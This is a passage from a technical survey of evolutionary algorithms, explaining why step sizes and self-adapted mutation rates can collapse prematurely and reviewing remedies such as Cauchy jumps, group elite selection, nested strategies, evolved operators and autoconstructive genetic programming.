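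The guarantee can be almost useless in practice. In the example, a floor of σ = 0.5 gives a normally distributed mutation about one chance in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ of reaching the better region. A floor of 2 makes escape easy but prevents the search from taking the short steps it needs to refine a solution. Rudolph conceded that such algorithms may take a finite but "transcomputationally long" time to find the right valley, and that they then need much more time to locate its lowest point accurately.

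Another remedy is to let σ shrink more slowly. For Cauchy mutations in one dimension, σ can fall in proportion to 1/k after k failures, because the chances of escape then behave like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose sum is infinite. For normal mutations, σ may fall only in proportion to 1/√(log k), so it shrinks by a factor of roughly 2.4 between the tenth failure and the millionth.

Escape is then certain, but it can take a very long time. In the example, a Cauchy search whose step size falls as 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on needs about 300,000 attempts for an even chance of escape and more than 10¹⁸ for a 90 per cent chance. The search also keeps to this slow schedule after it has found the right valley. Rudolph wrote a step-size rule of this kind and compared it with the ordinary one-fifth rule on a sum of squares, where the new rule converged very slowly. After many failures its correction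 factors are almost 1, so σ hardly changes in either direction.

Rudolph preferred an addition that takes less computation. The search keeps its usual rule and offspring, but in every generation it also produces one offspring from a Cauchy distribution of fixed width. The ordinary offspring provide fast local convergence, and the additional one keeps the chance of a long jump from falling to zero. In the example, a fixed width of 2 gives that offspring a 4.5 per cent chance per generation of landing between 4 and 6, or an average wait of 22 generations. The wait grows steeply with the number of variables. If ten independent coordinates all have to land in that range, the average wait is about 28 trillion generations.

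Using Cauchy mutations for all offspring can slow local convergence. Rudolph (1998) found that they give the same order of local convergence as normal mutations if their distribution is spherical, meaning equally spread in all directions, but slower convergence if it is not. The multivariate proof covers mutations with independent Cauchy components, which are not spherical.

Another option is to run the unchanged algorithm repeatedly from random starting points. If one start in five leads to a sufficiently good optimum, 14 runs give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and each successful run approaches its optimum exponentially fast. Rudolph considered this satisfactory for practical purposes, but left open how to tell in advance whether the regions that lead to good optima are large enough.

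### When the search fails to reach even a local optimum

Rudolph's search reached a local minimum, but success-based control can also halt a search where better points lie right next to the parent. Glasmachers (2017), in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*, worked out when this can happen to a strategy with one parent, one offspring and plus selection.

Glasmachers calls a point p-improvable if the chance of an improvement stays above p for all step sizes below some positive threshold. In two dimensions, a point is 1/5-improvable if the better points around it fill an angle of more than 72 degrees, a fifth of a full circle. Very short steps then succeed more than one time in five, so the one-fifth rule lengthens them.

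Suppose this holds everywhere outside some set of target points, with a threshold that stays away from zero on any closed region that excludes the targets. Suppose also that the points at least as good as the starting point form a bounded region, and that the function has no plateaus. Then the search comes arbitrarily close to the target set with probability 1. To prove this, Glasmachers measured progress by the volume of the region that is better than the current parent. This volume is more informative than the scores because the strategy only compares scores, so rescaling them without changing their order would not affect the search. If the search stayed away from the targets, σ would keep returning to a useful range, and each time there would be at least some fixed chance of removing at least some fixed volume. The search would eventually remove more than the starting volume, which is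 impossible because that volume is finite.

Smooth functions satisfy the condition wherever they have a slope, because a very short step on a slope succeeds almost half the time. On such functions the search approaches a critical point, where the slope is zero. The two-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley, has only one critical point, which is its global minimum. A search using the one-fifth rule therefore converges to that minimum from any starting point.

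A critical point can also be a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. On the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁³ + x₂²,

the points that are better than the origin form a cusp, which narrows as it approaches the origin. The chance that a mutation from the origin lands inside the cusp is roughly proportional to √σ. As σ shrinks by a constant factor, so does this chance, and the sum is again finite. Glasmachers proved that the search can converge to the origin with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if it starts there with a small enough σ, although there is no barrier and the way down begins at the parent itself.

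Sharp ridges have a similar effect. On f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + a·|x₂|, the search should follow the crease at x₂ = 0 toward ever smaller x₁. From a point on the crease, the better points fill a wedge that narrows as a increases. If a is less than about 1.38, the wedge is wider than 72 degrees and the theorem guarantees that the search keeps going. At a = 3, only about one offspring in ten produced from the crease succeeds, so the rule shortens the steps there. Simulations show premature convergence when a is large enough.

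In simulations, the search always got past steep quadratic saddles such as f(x₁, x₂) = 100x₁² − x₂², even though one would expect the same trouble there because only about 6 per cent of mutations from the saddle point succeed. Glasmachers (2021), in *The (1+1)-ES Reliably Overcomes Saddle Points*, proved that the search gets past every quadratic saddle that curves up or down in all its main directions with probability 1.

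The search can escape a saddle point because of what happens slightly away from it. When σ is small compared with the parent's distance from the saddle in the rising directions, at least two offspring in five succeed, so σ grows again relative to that distance. In every generation, the parent's position also shifts, on average, from the rising directions towards the falling ones. Once the falling directions dominate, the parent is below the level of the saddle, and plus selection prevents it from returning. A ridge has no such escape, because progress along the crease only leads to another point on it. The 2021 proof does not cover the cusp at the origin of x₁³ + x₂², because the function has no curvature there in the x₁ direction.

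Modifying the algorithm can also provide a guarantee. Glasmachers describes a method by Diouane and colleagues that makes step-size control follow a preset function, so that the search must decrease the score sufficiently. The method works with almost any evolution strategy on a broad class of objective functions. However, the preset function declines slowly, so the search no longer converges at a constant rate, though it is still much faster than random sampling.

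### Stagnation at a constraint boundary

In many practical problems, the best permitted solution lies on the edge of the permitted region. As a search approaches this edge, many of its offspring violate the constraint and are rejected. *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces* (Kramer, 2008) proved that the step size σ of a (1+1) strategy with a rule like Rechenberg's shrinks too early at such a boundary. For the proof, Kramer used a simplified distribution of mutations to derive the success rates and the expected change in σ at each step. Experiments supported the model.

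Suppose the parent sits on a straight boundary in two dimensions, and fitness improves fastest in a direction 20 degrees from the perpendicular that points out of the permitted region. Half of all short steps improve the score, but most of those break the constraint. The steps that improve the score and stay within bounds fill a wedge of only 20 degrees, so about one offspring in 18 succeeds. Because this is below one in five, the one-fifth rule shortens the steps. Shorter steps don't succeed more often, because the wedge has the same angle at every scale, so the steps keep shrinking and the search stalls even though it could improve steadily by moving along the boundary. Self-adaptation with comma selection appears vulnerable to the same problem when the angle is small.

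Arnold and Hansen, in *A (1+1)-CMA-ES for constrained optimisation*, addressed this by changing the shape of the mutations. Their strategy estimates the direction perpendicular to the constraint boundary from the accumulated steps that violate the constraint, and reduces the spread of mutations in that direction only. It can therefore approach the boundary closely and still take long steps along it.

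### A floor that causes the problem it should prevent

Rudolph's first remedy, a lower limit on the step size, has become common in problems that mix continuous and integer variables. Many strategies for such problems add a normally distributed random amount to each integer variable and round the result. If the standard deviation of that amount becomes much smaller than 1, rounding always returns the same integer and the variable stops changing, so designers set a lower limit on the standard deviation. In May 2026, Hamano, Uchida and Shirakawa proved in *Convergence Analysis of Evolution Strategies for Mixed-Integer Optimization* that this limit can make the continuous variables converge prematurely.

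In one analysis, a (1+1) strategy has already found the correct integers and has only the continuous variables left to optimize. Any offspring with a changed integer counts as a failure. With 100 variables of each kind, the usual minimum chance of changing each integer is 1 in 200. At that minimum, about 61 per cent of offspring keep all 100 integers correct.

After a success, the strategy raises σ, by a factor of 1.5 in the experiments, which also widens the spread of the integer mutations. At 1.5 times the floor, each integer changes with a probability of about 6 per cent, and the chance that all 100 stay correct falls to about 0.2 per cent. The resulting failures bring σ back to its earlier value, and failures at the floor are frequent enough to push σ lower still. The step size of the continuous variables therefore shrinks even when they are far from the optimum. With enough integer variables,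 the expected distance from the optimum never falls below a fixed fraction of its starting value.

The remedy is to add an upper limit. After a success, the strategy may increase the spread of an integer variable only if that variable changed in the successful offspring. The spreads of the other integer variables stay at the floor while σ grows for the continuous variables. Hamano and colleagues proved that this version converges at a constant rate, in a time proportional to the number of continuous variables.

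It still needs a suitable success target. In the example with 100 variables of each kind, 61 per cent of offspring have correct integers and at most about half of those can succeed, so the success rate is at most about 30 per cent. A target of one fifth is achievable, but with a target of one third, σ would keep falling.

The proofs use a function that compares the integers first and considers the continuous variables only if the integers tie. In experiments on an ordinary sum of squares, starting from incorrect integers, the version with only a lower limit found the right integers and then stalled on the continuous variables, while the version with both limits converged. A variant of CMA-ES with the same kind of lower limit avoided the stall either by adding the upper limit or by adjusting σ according to a smoothed success rate rather than each offspring's result.

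## Why evolved mutation rates are often too low for long-term progress

In Rudolph's proof, a fixed rule shortens the steps after every failure. Mutation rates that evolve under selection follow no such rule, yet they often fall far below the rate that would produce the most long-term progress. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with self-replicating computer programs, in which researchers first measured the best rate and then let the rate evolve.

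### Fixed and evolving rates in Avida

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions. A program reproduced by copying its genome line by line, and its offspring replaced a randomly chosen program. Programs could evolve the ability to compute any of 77 logic functions, such as checking which digits of two binary numbers match. Each rewarded function doubled a program's running speed, which let it reproduce faster. Fitness was a program's expected growth rate relative to the ancestor's, which could copy itself but compute none of the logic functions.

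The team first ran populations at 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, with 50 runs for each rate. After about 15,000 generations, populations with a rate of about 4.64 were the fittest. The team then gave each program its own rate, which its offspring inherited. In any generation the rate had an even chance of changing, typically by about 7 per cent up or down. Fifty of these runs started at a rate of 10 and 50 at 0.001.

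The evolving rates ended far below 4.64, the best fixed rate, whether they started at 0.001 or 10. Those that started low rose for a while but stayed more than a hundred times too low. Those that started high fell past the best rate and kept falling. The average logarithm (base 10) of final fitness was 14.45 at the best fixed rate, 4.61 for populations that started high and 1.23 for those that started low. These are equivalent to about 48, 15 and 4 doublings of the ancestor's fitness.

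The populations with evolving rates were also less fit at nearly all intermediate times. This matters because the best rate might change during a run, which would make a low final rate a poor guide to how well the population had adjusted its rate earlier. The result held when the team changed the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions, the stability of the environment, and the size and frequency of changes in the rate. It held even when rates were up to 1.6 times more likely to rise than to fall. The paper describes these variants but does not print their data.

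### Immediate costs and delayed benefits

About 37 per cent of offspring are exact copies of their parent at one mutation per genome, compared with fewer than 1 per cent at 4.64. Many mutations do nothing, but most of those that have an effect are harmful. A program with a low rate therefore passes on its working genome more reliably from the first generation. A high rate helps only once a useful mutation appears and spreads, and the high-rate programs may have died out by then.

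The fixed-rate runs show the same conflict over time. Before generation 50, the populations with the lowest mutation rate were the fittest. A rate of 2.2 gave the best results between generations 50 and 230, and a rate of 4.64 did so after that.

Clune and colleagues tested the explanation by putting programs that mutated at 4.64, the long-run optimum, into one population with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs eliminated their rivals in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs, although they could never improve. Programs with rates of 1 and 2.15 also won all 50 of their contests against the long-run optimum, in fewer than 800 generations, so selection favoured moderate cuts in the rate as well as extreme ones. A similar tendency to favour quick gains, called short-horizon bias, arises when researchers tune the training of neural networks.

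### The effect of fitness valleys

If the wait for useful mutations causes the problem, evolved rates should be close to the best rate where useful mutations are easy to reach. The standard Avida landscape is rugged, so Clune and colleagues built a simpler one. Each genome had ten positions, each holding one of two instructions, and its fitness depended only on its number of copies of a key instruction. The environment switched every 300 generations between favouring the key instruction and penalizing it. To create a fitness valley, the team gave the lowest possible fitness to genomes with intermediate numbers of the key instruction.

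With no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rates evolved to near-optimal values. These populations were slightly fitter than those with the best fixed rate, since their rates could adjust during the run. With wider valleys, the evolved rates fell orders of magnitude below the optimum, and the populations were far less fit than those with the best fixed rate. Wider valleys raised the best rate, because crossing them took more mutations, but lowered the rate that evolved.

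Another set of contests isolated the effect of waiting for a program to cross a fitness valley. On a landscape with a valley of width three, the best mutation rate was 0.24. The team ran 250 contests between programs with this rate and programs with a rate of 0.06, starting from equal numbers. When all the programs began on the lower peak, the low-rate programs took over in 24 contests and the high-rate programs in 149, while 77 remained undecided after 300 generations. The team then repeated the contests with one high-rate program already on the far side of the valley. The high-rate programs took over in 242 contests and the low-rate programs in none.

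The low-rate programs lost most contests even when their rivals had to wait. Very low rates still evolved over whole runs because each run contained 50 changes of season, and each change that followed adaptation to a peak started a new wait. The fall in rates also reinforces itself. If a population needs three simultaneous mutations to cross a valley, halving the mutation rate makes a crossing about eight times less likely. The next wait is then longer, which gives programs with still lower rates more time to take over. Varying how often the rate itself changed, over four orders of magnitude, affected how fast it fell but not where it settled.

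Glickman and Sycara studied the problem in *Reasons for Premature Convergence of Self-Adapting Mutation Rates* (2000). In *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (2022), Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu credit both them and the Avida team with explaining that most mutations are harmful, so a lineage preserves its fitness best by mutating less, and that self-adaptation succeeds mainly on relatively smooth landscapes.

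The Avida programs reproduced asexually, which should have helped higher rates to evolve, because recombination would have separated a high rate from the useful mutations it produced. Recombination can separate step sizes from solutions in evolution strategies in much the same way. Populations were also large, which limited the role of chance, though the effect of population size remains untested. Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed rate often outperforms a self-adapted one on complex problems. But the right fixed rate depends on the problem, and finding it in Avida took 750 runs.

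### Proofs that self-adapted rates can succeed

Mathematical work on bit strings gives a more favourable picture. Much of it uses LeadingOnes, a function that counts the ones before the first zero, so 1101 scores 2. In *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, Dang and Lehre turned this function into a trap by giving the all-zeros string a score of m. Every other string scores less unless it begins with at least m ones, so a population that starts at all zeros has to pass through worse strings to escape. Selection rejects these strings, so the expected escape time grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to m, where n is the length of the string.

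Dang and Lehre's algorithm instead draws two candidates at random for each offspring and lets the better one reproduce. Each candidate carries one of two preset mutation rates, which on average flip about 0.4 bits or at least 1.1 bits per string. Each offspring has a 1 in 20 chance of switching to the other rate. The high rate moves many strings off the all-zeros peak, and some of them start to accumulate leading ones. Once a string has many leading ones, the high rate usually destroys some of them, so candidates with the low rate take over. For suitable values of m and a small population, the expected time grows roughly as n².

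Fixed rates below about 0.41 or above about 0.69 flips per string provably need exponential time on this function. The proofs don't cover rates in between, so a fixed rate in that range might also work.

Self-adaptation's success here depends on setting the low rate precisely. At about 0.405 flips per string, a third of the copies of a peak string are altered, which holds the peak's share of the population near one half. If the share is any larger, the strings that have fallen off the peak reproduce too slowly to climb. The proof requires a low rate within about 0.01 of this value, so that occasional switches to the high rate reduce the share enough for those strings to climb. If one of the preset rates were zero, intact copies of the peak would fill nearly the whole population and the search would probably stay trapped, as in Avida.

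*A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) lists only three rigorous results in favour of self-adaptation on discrete problems, including the one by Dang and Lehre. Another, from *Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates* (2018), concerns a smooth function that counts the ones in a string. On this function, a search with one parent and enough self-adapting offspring is faster than any known fixed-rate version, and it matches the best running time possible for a broad class of mutation-based algorithms.

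The third result comes from *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure* (Case and Lehre, 2020), which analysed a version of LeadingOnes in which only the first k of n bits count and the algorithm does not know k. With a fixed rate that is safe for every k, the algorithm takes time proportional to nk. The self-adaptive algorithm multiplies each offspring's rate by a factor above or below 1, and takes time proportional to k² at most, the same as if it knew k. With 10,000 bits of which 100 matter, the self-adaptive algorithm is about 100 times faster if the constants are similar.

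### Noisy scores and moving targets

Later proofs extend these results to problems where the score is unreliable or the target moves. *Self-adaptation Can Improve the Noise-tolerance of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lehre and Qin, 2023) studies LeadingOnes with noise that sometimes replaces the true score with a constant minus that score, which can make the worse of two candidates look better. The setup again uses two preset mutation rates and contests between two candidates. The high rate flips a constant average number of bits per string, while the low rate flips fewer as the string gets longer.

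| Choice of mutation rate | Time without noise | Time with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | At most of order n² | Exponential at some noise levels |
| Always low | At least of order n² log n | At most of order n³ |
| Random choice for each mutation | At most of order n² | Exponential at some noise levels |
| Self-adapted | At most of order n² | At most of order n³ |

Self-adaptation has the best guarantee in both columns, and it needs no information about the noise. These bounds hold for every constant noise level below one half, if the population is large enough and candidates seldom switch rates. Noise makes it harder for selection to remove damaged strings, so here, unlike in Avida, a low mutation rate is right for both the short run and the long run.

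In *Self-adaptation Can Help Evolutionary Algorithms Track Dynamic Optima*, Lehre and Qin (2023) studied a moving target, a bit pattern that the start of the string has to match. The pattern changes by one bit at a time, growing much longer and then shrinking again. The search has a limited number of evaluations to match each new pattern. A high mutation rate destroys long patterns, while a rate low enough to preserve them makes the search too slow to match short patterns within that limit. Lehre and Qin proved that a search with any fixed rate has an exponentially small chance of reaching the final target, whereas their self-adaptive algorithm follows the whole sequence with a probability close to 1.

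These proofs are consistent with the Avida results because they concern problems on which the wait for a useful mutation is short. On LeadingOnes, flipping the first zero always improves the string, and in the moving problem each new pattern differs from the old one by at most one bit. The exception is Dang and Lehre's trap, where the preset rates prevent the population from settling on a rate near zero.

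The algorithms of Case and Lehre and of the moving-target study also keep the mutation rate from falling below a small constant number of flips per string. Case and Lehre say they need this floor only for technical reasons in the proof. A change to selection may matter more. When two candidates have the same score, both algorithms favour the one with the higher mutation rate, as does the algorithm in the noise study. In that study, Lehre and Qin warn that ranking by fitness alone can let candidates with low rates dominate and prevent the exploration needed for faster progress. However, this rule only breaks ties, so it doesn't help when nearly every mutation lowers the score.

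Qin and Lehre (2022) tested a stronger version of this idea, in which a high mutation rate is a second objective alongside fitness. A candidate with lower fitness can then survive because it mutates more. On a function with two peaks and scattered local optima, their algorithm outperformed eleven other search methods. Its advantage grew on harder combinatorial problems, and it beat a specialized solver on several difficult logic problems. The experimenter has added a direct reward for high mutation rates to help the search reach its original goal.

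### Judging a rate by its best result

Another remedy keeps fitness as the only objective but has selection judge each mutation rate by its best result instead of its average. Suppose a low rate leaves ten solutions almost unchanged, while a high rate makes nine of them worse by 5 points and improves the tenth by 3. The high rate has a worse average, but the search can discard the nine failures and keep the improvement, so the best result is a better measure of what the rate contributes.

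Earlier researchers had used this principle to choose among a fixed set of mutation operators. Kumar and colleagues applied it to continuously evolving mutation rates in an algorithm called group elite selection. The rates are step sizes σ, and lower scores are better. In a typical run with 101 solutions and ten rates, each generation works as follows.

1. Keep the best solution unchanged and draw 100 parents from the better part of the population.
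2. Divide the parents into ten groups and mutate each group with its own σ.
3. Credit each σ with the largest improvement that any member of its group made over its parent.
4. Keep the σ with the most credit. Replace the others with copies of the top-ranked values, each multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2.

The algorithm uses no more evaluations than a search with a fixed rate. With a single group, it is a fixed-rate search, and with one solution per group, it resembles ordinary self-adaptation. In tests, performance dropped quickly as the number of groups approached either extreme.

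Kumar and colleagues also proved why this measure should keep σ above zero. When σ is small, the function around a solution looks like a straight slope, and the change in score is approximately

σ · ‖∇f‖ · N(0,1),

where ‖∇f‖ is the steepness of the slope. The average change is zero for every small σ, so the average gives no reason to raise σ. The expected best of ten changes, however, is about −1.54 · σ · ‖∇f‖, an improvement that grows with σ. A rate of zero therefore cannot be the best choice by this measure.

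The argument requires a slope, and there is none at the bottom of a valley. In the earlier example of a low hill and a distant higher one, one offspring in a thousand reached the higher hill. A group of ten has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing such an offspring, so the tiny step size still gets more credit in almost every generation. With a group of a thousand, the chance is 63 per cent. Judging by the best result therefore helps with rare successes only if the groups are large enough to be likely to contain one.

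The method did well on several rugged functions in the experiments. The next table gives average final scores with 30 variables and widely scattered starting points. Ackley is rugged like Rastrigin. The best possible score on all three functions is zero.

| Method | Ackley | Rastrigin | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group elite selection | 1.0 | 150.0 | 0.0 |
| Same algorithm, judging by the average | 15.6 | 1,517.0 | 500.6 |
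| Self-adaptation | 11.0 | 1,108.8 | 0.0 |
| One-fifth rule | 3.1 | 320.9 | 0.3 |
| Best of ten fixed rates | 2.7 | 210.4 | 2.1 |

Judging mutation rates by their average result instead of their best ruined the algorithm, so the choice of measure matters. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary self-adaptation, in effect, also judges rates by their average result. The comparison is loose, because the sphere column shows that self-adaptation solved the sphere while the version that used averages did not.

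Kumar and colleagues estimated the best long-run mutation rates using a reference method that paused every 100 generations, tried ten rates for the next 100, and continued with the most successful. On most of the functions, group elite selection kept its rates closer to this reference than the other practical methods did.

Group elite selection did not do best in every test. With 1,000 variables and widely scattered starting points, it scored 17.1 on Ackley, barely better than self-adaptation at 17.3 and well behind the best fixed rate at 12.0. With 100 variables and starting points close to the optimum, self-adaptation scored 94.0 on Rastrigin, better than group elite selection at 111.1. The one-fifth rule did best at evolving neural networks to classify images.

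Group elite selection also failed on MountainCar, a control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the rewards were too sparse. If every car in every group fails to reach the top, all the mutation rates get the same credit, and selection can't favor any of them.

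## Evolving the settings and operators of the search at a second level

Group elite selection compares groups of solutions after a single generation, so it cannot reward a setting whose benefits take hundreds of generations to appear. A two-level search can make comparisons over more generations because its inner searches run in isolation before an outer search chooses between their settings. The same approach works for the operators that produce offspring and for the rules a program uses to improve itself.

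### Populations that compete as wholes

Rechenberg and Herdy developed nested evolution strategies from the idea that choosing strategy parameters is itself an optimization problem. Arnold and MacLeod analysed a simple version with two populations:

1. Start from a search point x and a step size σ.
2. Draw a factor β between 1.2 and 1.4.
3. Run two separate populations from x for γ generations, one with step size βσ and the other with σ/β.
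4. Compare the points that the two populations have reached. The better point becomes the new x, and the step size that led to it becomes the new σ.
5. Return to the second step.

All offspring in a population share one σ, as in cumulative adaptation. The outer level evaluates each σ by the progress of the whole population, which removes the mismatch between individual and population.

Ridge functions show how much depends on the isolation time γ. On a sharp ridge, the score to maximize is

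f(x) = x₁ − d·R,

where x₁ is the position along the crest, R is the distance from the crest, and d sets how steeply the sides fall away. A search can raise its score by advancing along the crest or by moving closer to it. Moving closer brings quick gains, but these end when R reaches zero, while the search can advance along the crest forever. Long steps produce faster progress along the crest but also keep the population farther away from it.

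Beyer and Hellwig (2012), in *Mutation Strength Control by Meta-ES on the Sharp Ridge*, calculated how long the comparison has to last. In one of their examples, with 1,000 variables and d = 5, the best three of ten offspring survive. A population with step size σ then advances by about 0.21σ per generation and settles at a distance from the crest that lowers its score by about 798σ points.

Suppose σ is 1 and the two populations use step sizes of 1.2 and 0.83. The one with longer steps gains about 0.077 points more per generation, but its greater distance from the crest costs it an extra 293 points. After 1,000 generations it has made up only 77 of those points, so the outer level chooses the shorter steps. After 5,000 generations it is 90 points ahead, and the outer level chooses the longer steps. The two draw level at

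γ̂ = N(1 + d²)/(2μc²),

which is 3,821 generations here. N is the number of variables, μ is the number of survivors, and c is the expected average of the μ largest of λ standard normal draws, about 1.07 in this case.

Experiments confirmed the prediction on both sides of this threshold. With an isolation time of 7,641 generations, σ rose after every comparison, increasing 95-fold over the run's 25 periods. With 1,911 generations, σ kept shrinking and the search converged prematurely on the crest. Both searches used the same fitness function and inner algorithm. At the threshold, chance visibly affected the run, and the results departed from the theory.

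The early part of a run can wrongly suggest that the outer level is working well. In another test, Beyer and Hellwig started far from the crest with d = 2 and an isolation time of 368 generations, half the critical value. The step size σ rose at first, because long steps approach the crest fastest from a distance, but it began to shrink once the search was close to the crest.

A larger population can replace a longer isolation time when there are very many variables, because the outcome then depends on the number of evaluations each inner run receives. The substitution worked less well with 30 variables. When Beyer and Hellwig held the product of population size (μ) and isolation time (γ) at 256, small populations with long isolation times made more progress than large populations with short ones.

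On ridges with a rounded crest, where the score falls with the square of the distance, the benefit of a longer comparison is more gradual. With 400 variables and three survivors out of ten, Arnold and MacLeod's equations imply that an isolation time of 118 generations gives half the greatest possible speed, 470 gives three quarters and 1,880 gives seven eighths. Their experiments matched the theory fairly well for the longer isolation times, but less well for the shortest. Ordinary self-adaptation performed worst of the four methods of step-size control they compared on ridges, and the nested strategy showed the most potential. With many variables, the nested strategy also made progress at noise levels that drove the step size of cumulative adaptation to zero.

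Long isolation has two drawbacks. Running two populations doubles the number of evaluations per generation, so Beyer and Hellwig's successful run of 25 periods took about 3.8 million evaluations. Isolation also delays changes in σ, and Herdy found in 1992 that this delay could slow the search on the sphere function.

Herdy responded by adding a third level that evolved the isolation time. In the long run, this version did well on both spheres and ridges. But each added level multiplies the number of evaluations, and the designer still has to choose how long the third level waits before comparing isolation times.

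An outer search can also tune a complete algorithm before anyone uses it. Grefenstette (1986), in *Optimization of Control Parameters for Genetic Algorithms*, used a genetic algorithm to tune the settings of genetic algorithms. Each candidate in the outer algorithm is a set of settings, scored by how well an inner algorithm performs with them. A Georgia Tech guide credits this study with a widely used combination: a population of 30, a 90 per cent chance that two parents recombine, and a 1 per cent chance of flipping each bit. The guide recommends it when evaluating a larger population would take too much computation.

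Grefenstette's method produces fixed settings, whereas a nested evolution strategy keeps adjusting σ as it runs. Population-based training later applied a similar competition between settings to neural networks.

### Evolving the operators themselves

In genetic programming, the candidate solutions are programs, usually represented as trees. The expression AND(x, NOT(y)), for example, has AND at its root and two branches, x and NOT(y). The main operator is crossover, which cuts a branch from one parent and grafts it onto another. Since crossover is itself a program, evolution can in principle improve it too. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in a 1987 thesis, adding higher levels that evolve the programs that modify the operators.

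*Meta-Genetic Programming* (Edmonds, 2001) tested a version of genetic programming with one population of solutions and another of operators. Each operator was a tree of instructions for taking two parent programs apart and combining the pieces. For example, one instruction moved to a neighbouring branch, and another substituted a branch of one program into the other. A fixed set of ordinary operators modified the operator population.

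The first trials failed because the operators destroyed the variation among the solutions too quickly. To find out why, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to a population of 10,000 programs. Average fitness barely rose, from 4.01 to 4.06, while the standard deviation of fitness fell from 0.64 to 0.58 and the programs became shallower. Operators equivalent to half of an ordinary crossover lowered fitness by about 2 per cent on average, but preserved variation well. An operator's immediate effect on average fitness was therefore a poor guide to its value for the search.

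Edmonds removed the instructions that reduced variety most, including one that cut a program down to a single branch. Edmonds also had to reduce the scores of copying operators heavily to maintain useful variation. An operator's basic score was the average ratio of fitness after its use to fitness before, so an operator that only copied a program scored exactly 1, while most operators that changed something scored less than 1 because most changes are harmful. Copying operators therefore soon dominated the population, much as non-mutating programs took over in Avida.

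With these changes, the method could solve a difficult test problem, which was to build a program from AND, OR and NOT that determines whether an odd number of its four inputs are true. Edmonds compared 14 runs of the method with 14 runs of ordinary genetic programming. The best run with evolved operators found a perfect solution after 28,800 evaluations, and the best ordinary run found one after 55,800. These figures cover only the fastest run of each method, so they are little evidence of how reliable either one is. On average, the runs with evolved operators improved quickly and then stopped improving, while the ordinary runs slowed down but never stopped completely.

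The method was also fragile. When Edmonds limited the depth of the programs to about 10, progress ended as soon as the programs reached the limit, after some 30 generations. At a depth limit, the operator population settled on combinations of instructions that amounted to copying, despite the penalty. A later system that also evolved its operators as trees had more success. *Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques* (Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo, 2017) reports that this system reduced the loss of diversity and found better solutions to numerical test problems.

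### Programs that build their own offspring

In Lee Spector's autoconstructive evolution, each program contains both a solution to the problem and the code that produces its offspring, so the search needs no separate population of operators. A useful way of producing offspring can spread together with the solutions it helps create.

The simplest way for a program to reproduce is to copy itself exactly. *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) explains why this would end evolution. If a copying program performs reasonably well, its identical descendants soon fill the population and can produce nothing new. Adding mutations from outside would restore variation, but programs would then not need to evolve their own ways of producing it.

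Spector's early systems therefore banned exact copies. One of them, Pushpop, could solve only simple problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2 from examples. Later systems extended the ban to other ways of reproducing that led nowhere. The 2016 system, AutoDoG, has a stricter test for every new program:

1. Run the program several times, with itself as its mate, to produce temporary children.
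2. Check that all the children differ from the program and from each other, and that some differ from it by different amounts.
3. If the program fails, replace it with a random one and test that. If the random program also fails, add an empty program to the population instead.

AutoDoG also selects parents in a way that protects diversity. To choose each parent, it goes through the test cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on each case in turn. A program that is unusually good at a few difficult cases can therefore become a parent even if its average score is low.

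AutoDoG solved a programming exercise that earlier autoconstructive systems could not. The task was to print a text with every space replaced by a line break and to count the remaining characters. AutoDoG succeeded in about 5 to 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 50 per cent for the best earlier work with human-designed operators. Spector and colleagues did not know which of the new features caused the improvement.

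They also compared one successful AutoDoG run with one ordinary run to see whether the methods of reproduction had evolved. In the ordinary run, children differed from their parents by fewer than about 200 edits. In the AutoDoG run, half of the children were within 20 edits of their parents, but some differed by nearly 2,500. Distinct clusters of distances appeared and disappeared, which suggests that the population went through different ways of producing offspring. The eventual solution descended from a random program that entered in generation 91 because an offspring had failed the diversity test.

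Passing the test does not guarantee that a program reproduces usefully. Spector and colleagues wanted descendants that differ in how they vary their own offspring, but they acknowledge that their test cannot ensure this. A program could pass, for instance, by inserting different amounts of meaningless code into each child. In a 2017 presentation, Spector called autoconstruction "like genetic programming, but harder and less successful", though he suggested that it might have greater potential.

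### Why evolved programs accumulate useless code

Meaningless code also builds up in ordinary genetic programming, where it is known as bloat. In the expression OR(x, AND(AND(y, NOT(y)), z)), for example, y and NOT(y) cannot both be true, so the second branch of OR is always false and the whole expression is equivalent to x. Crossover could replace z with a branch of any size without changing the result.

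One explanation is that inactive code protects a program's offspring. Crossover usually makes a program worse when it hits active code, and the chance of such a hit falls as inactive code accumulates. In the 1990s, Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf expressed this as an effective fitness:

fₑ = f · (1 − p_c · (Cₑ/Cₐ) · p_d).

Here f is the ordinary fitness, p_c is the probability of crossover, Cₑ is the length of the active code, Cₐ is the total length, and p_d is the probability that crossover in active code makes the program worse.

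Suppose two programs both have a fitness of 1 and 20 active instructions, but the second also has 60 inactive ones. Crossover has a probability of 0.9 and does harm in 80 per cent of the cases where it hits active code. The first program has an effective fitness of 1 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.28. The second has an effective fitness of 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.82, because only a quarter of its instructions are active. The longer program therefore passes on its abilities intact almost three times as often. Even if its fitness were only half that of the shorter program, its effective fitness would be 0.41, still higher than the shorter program's.

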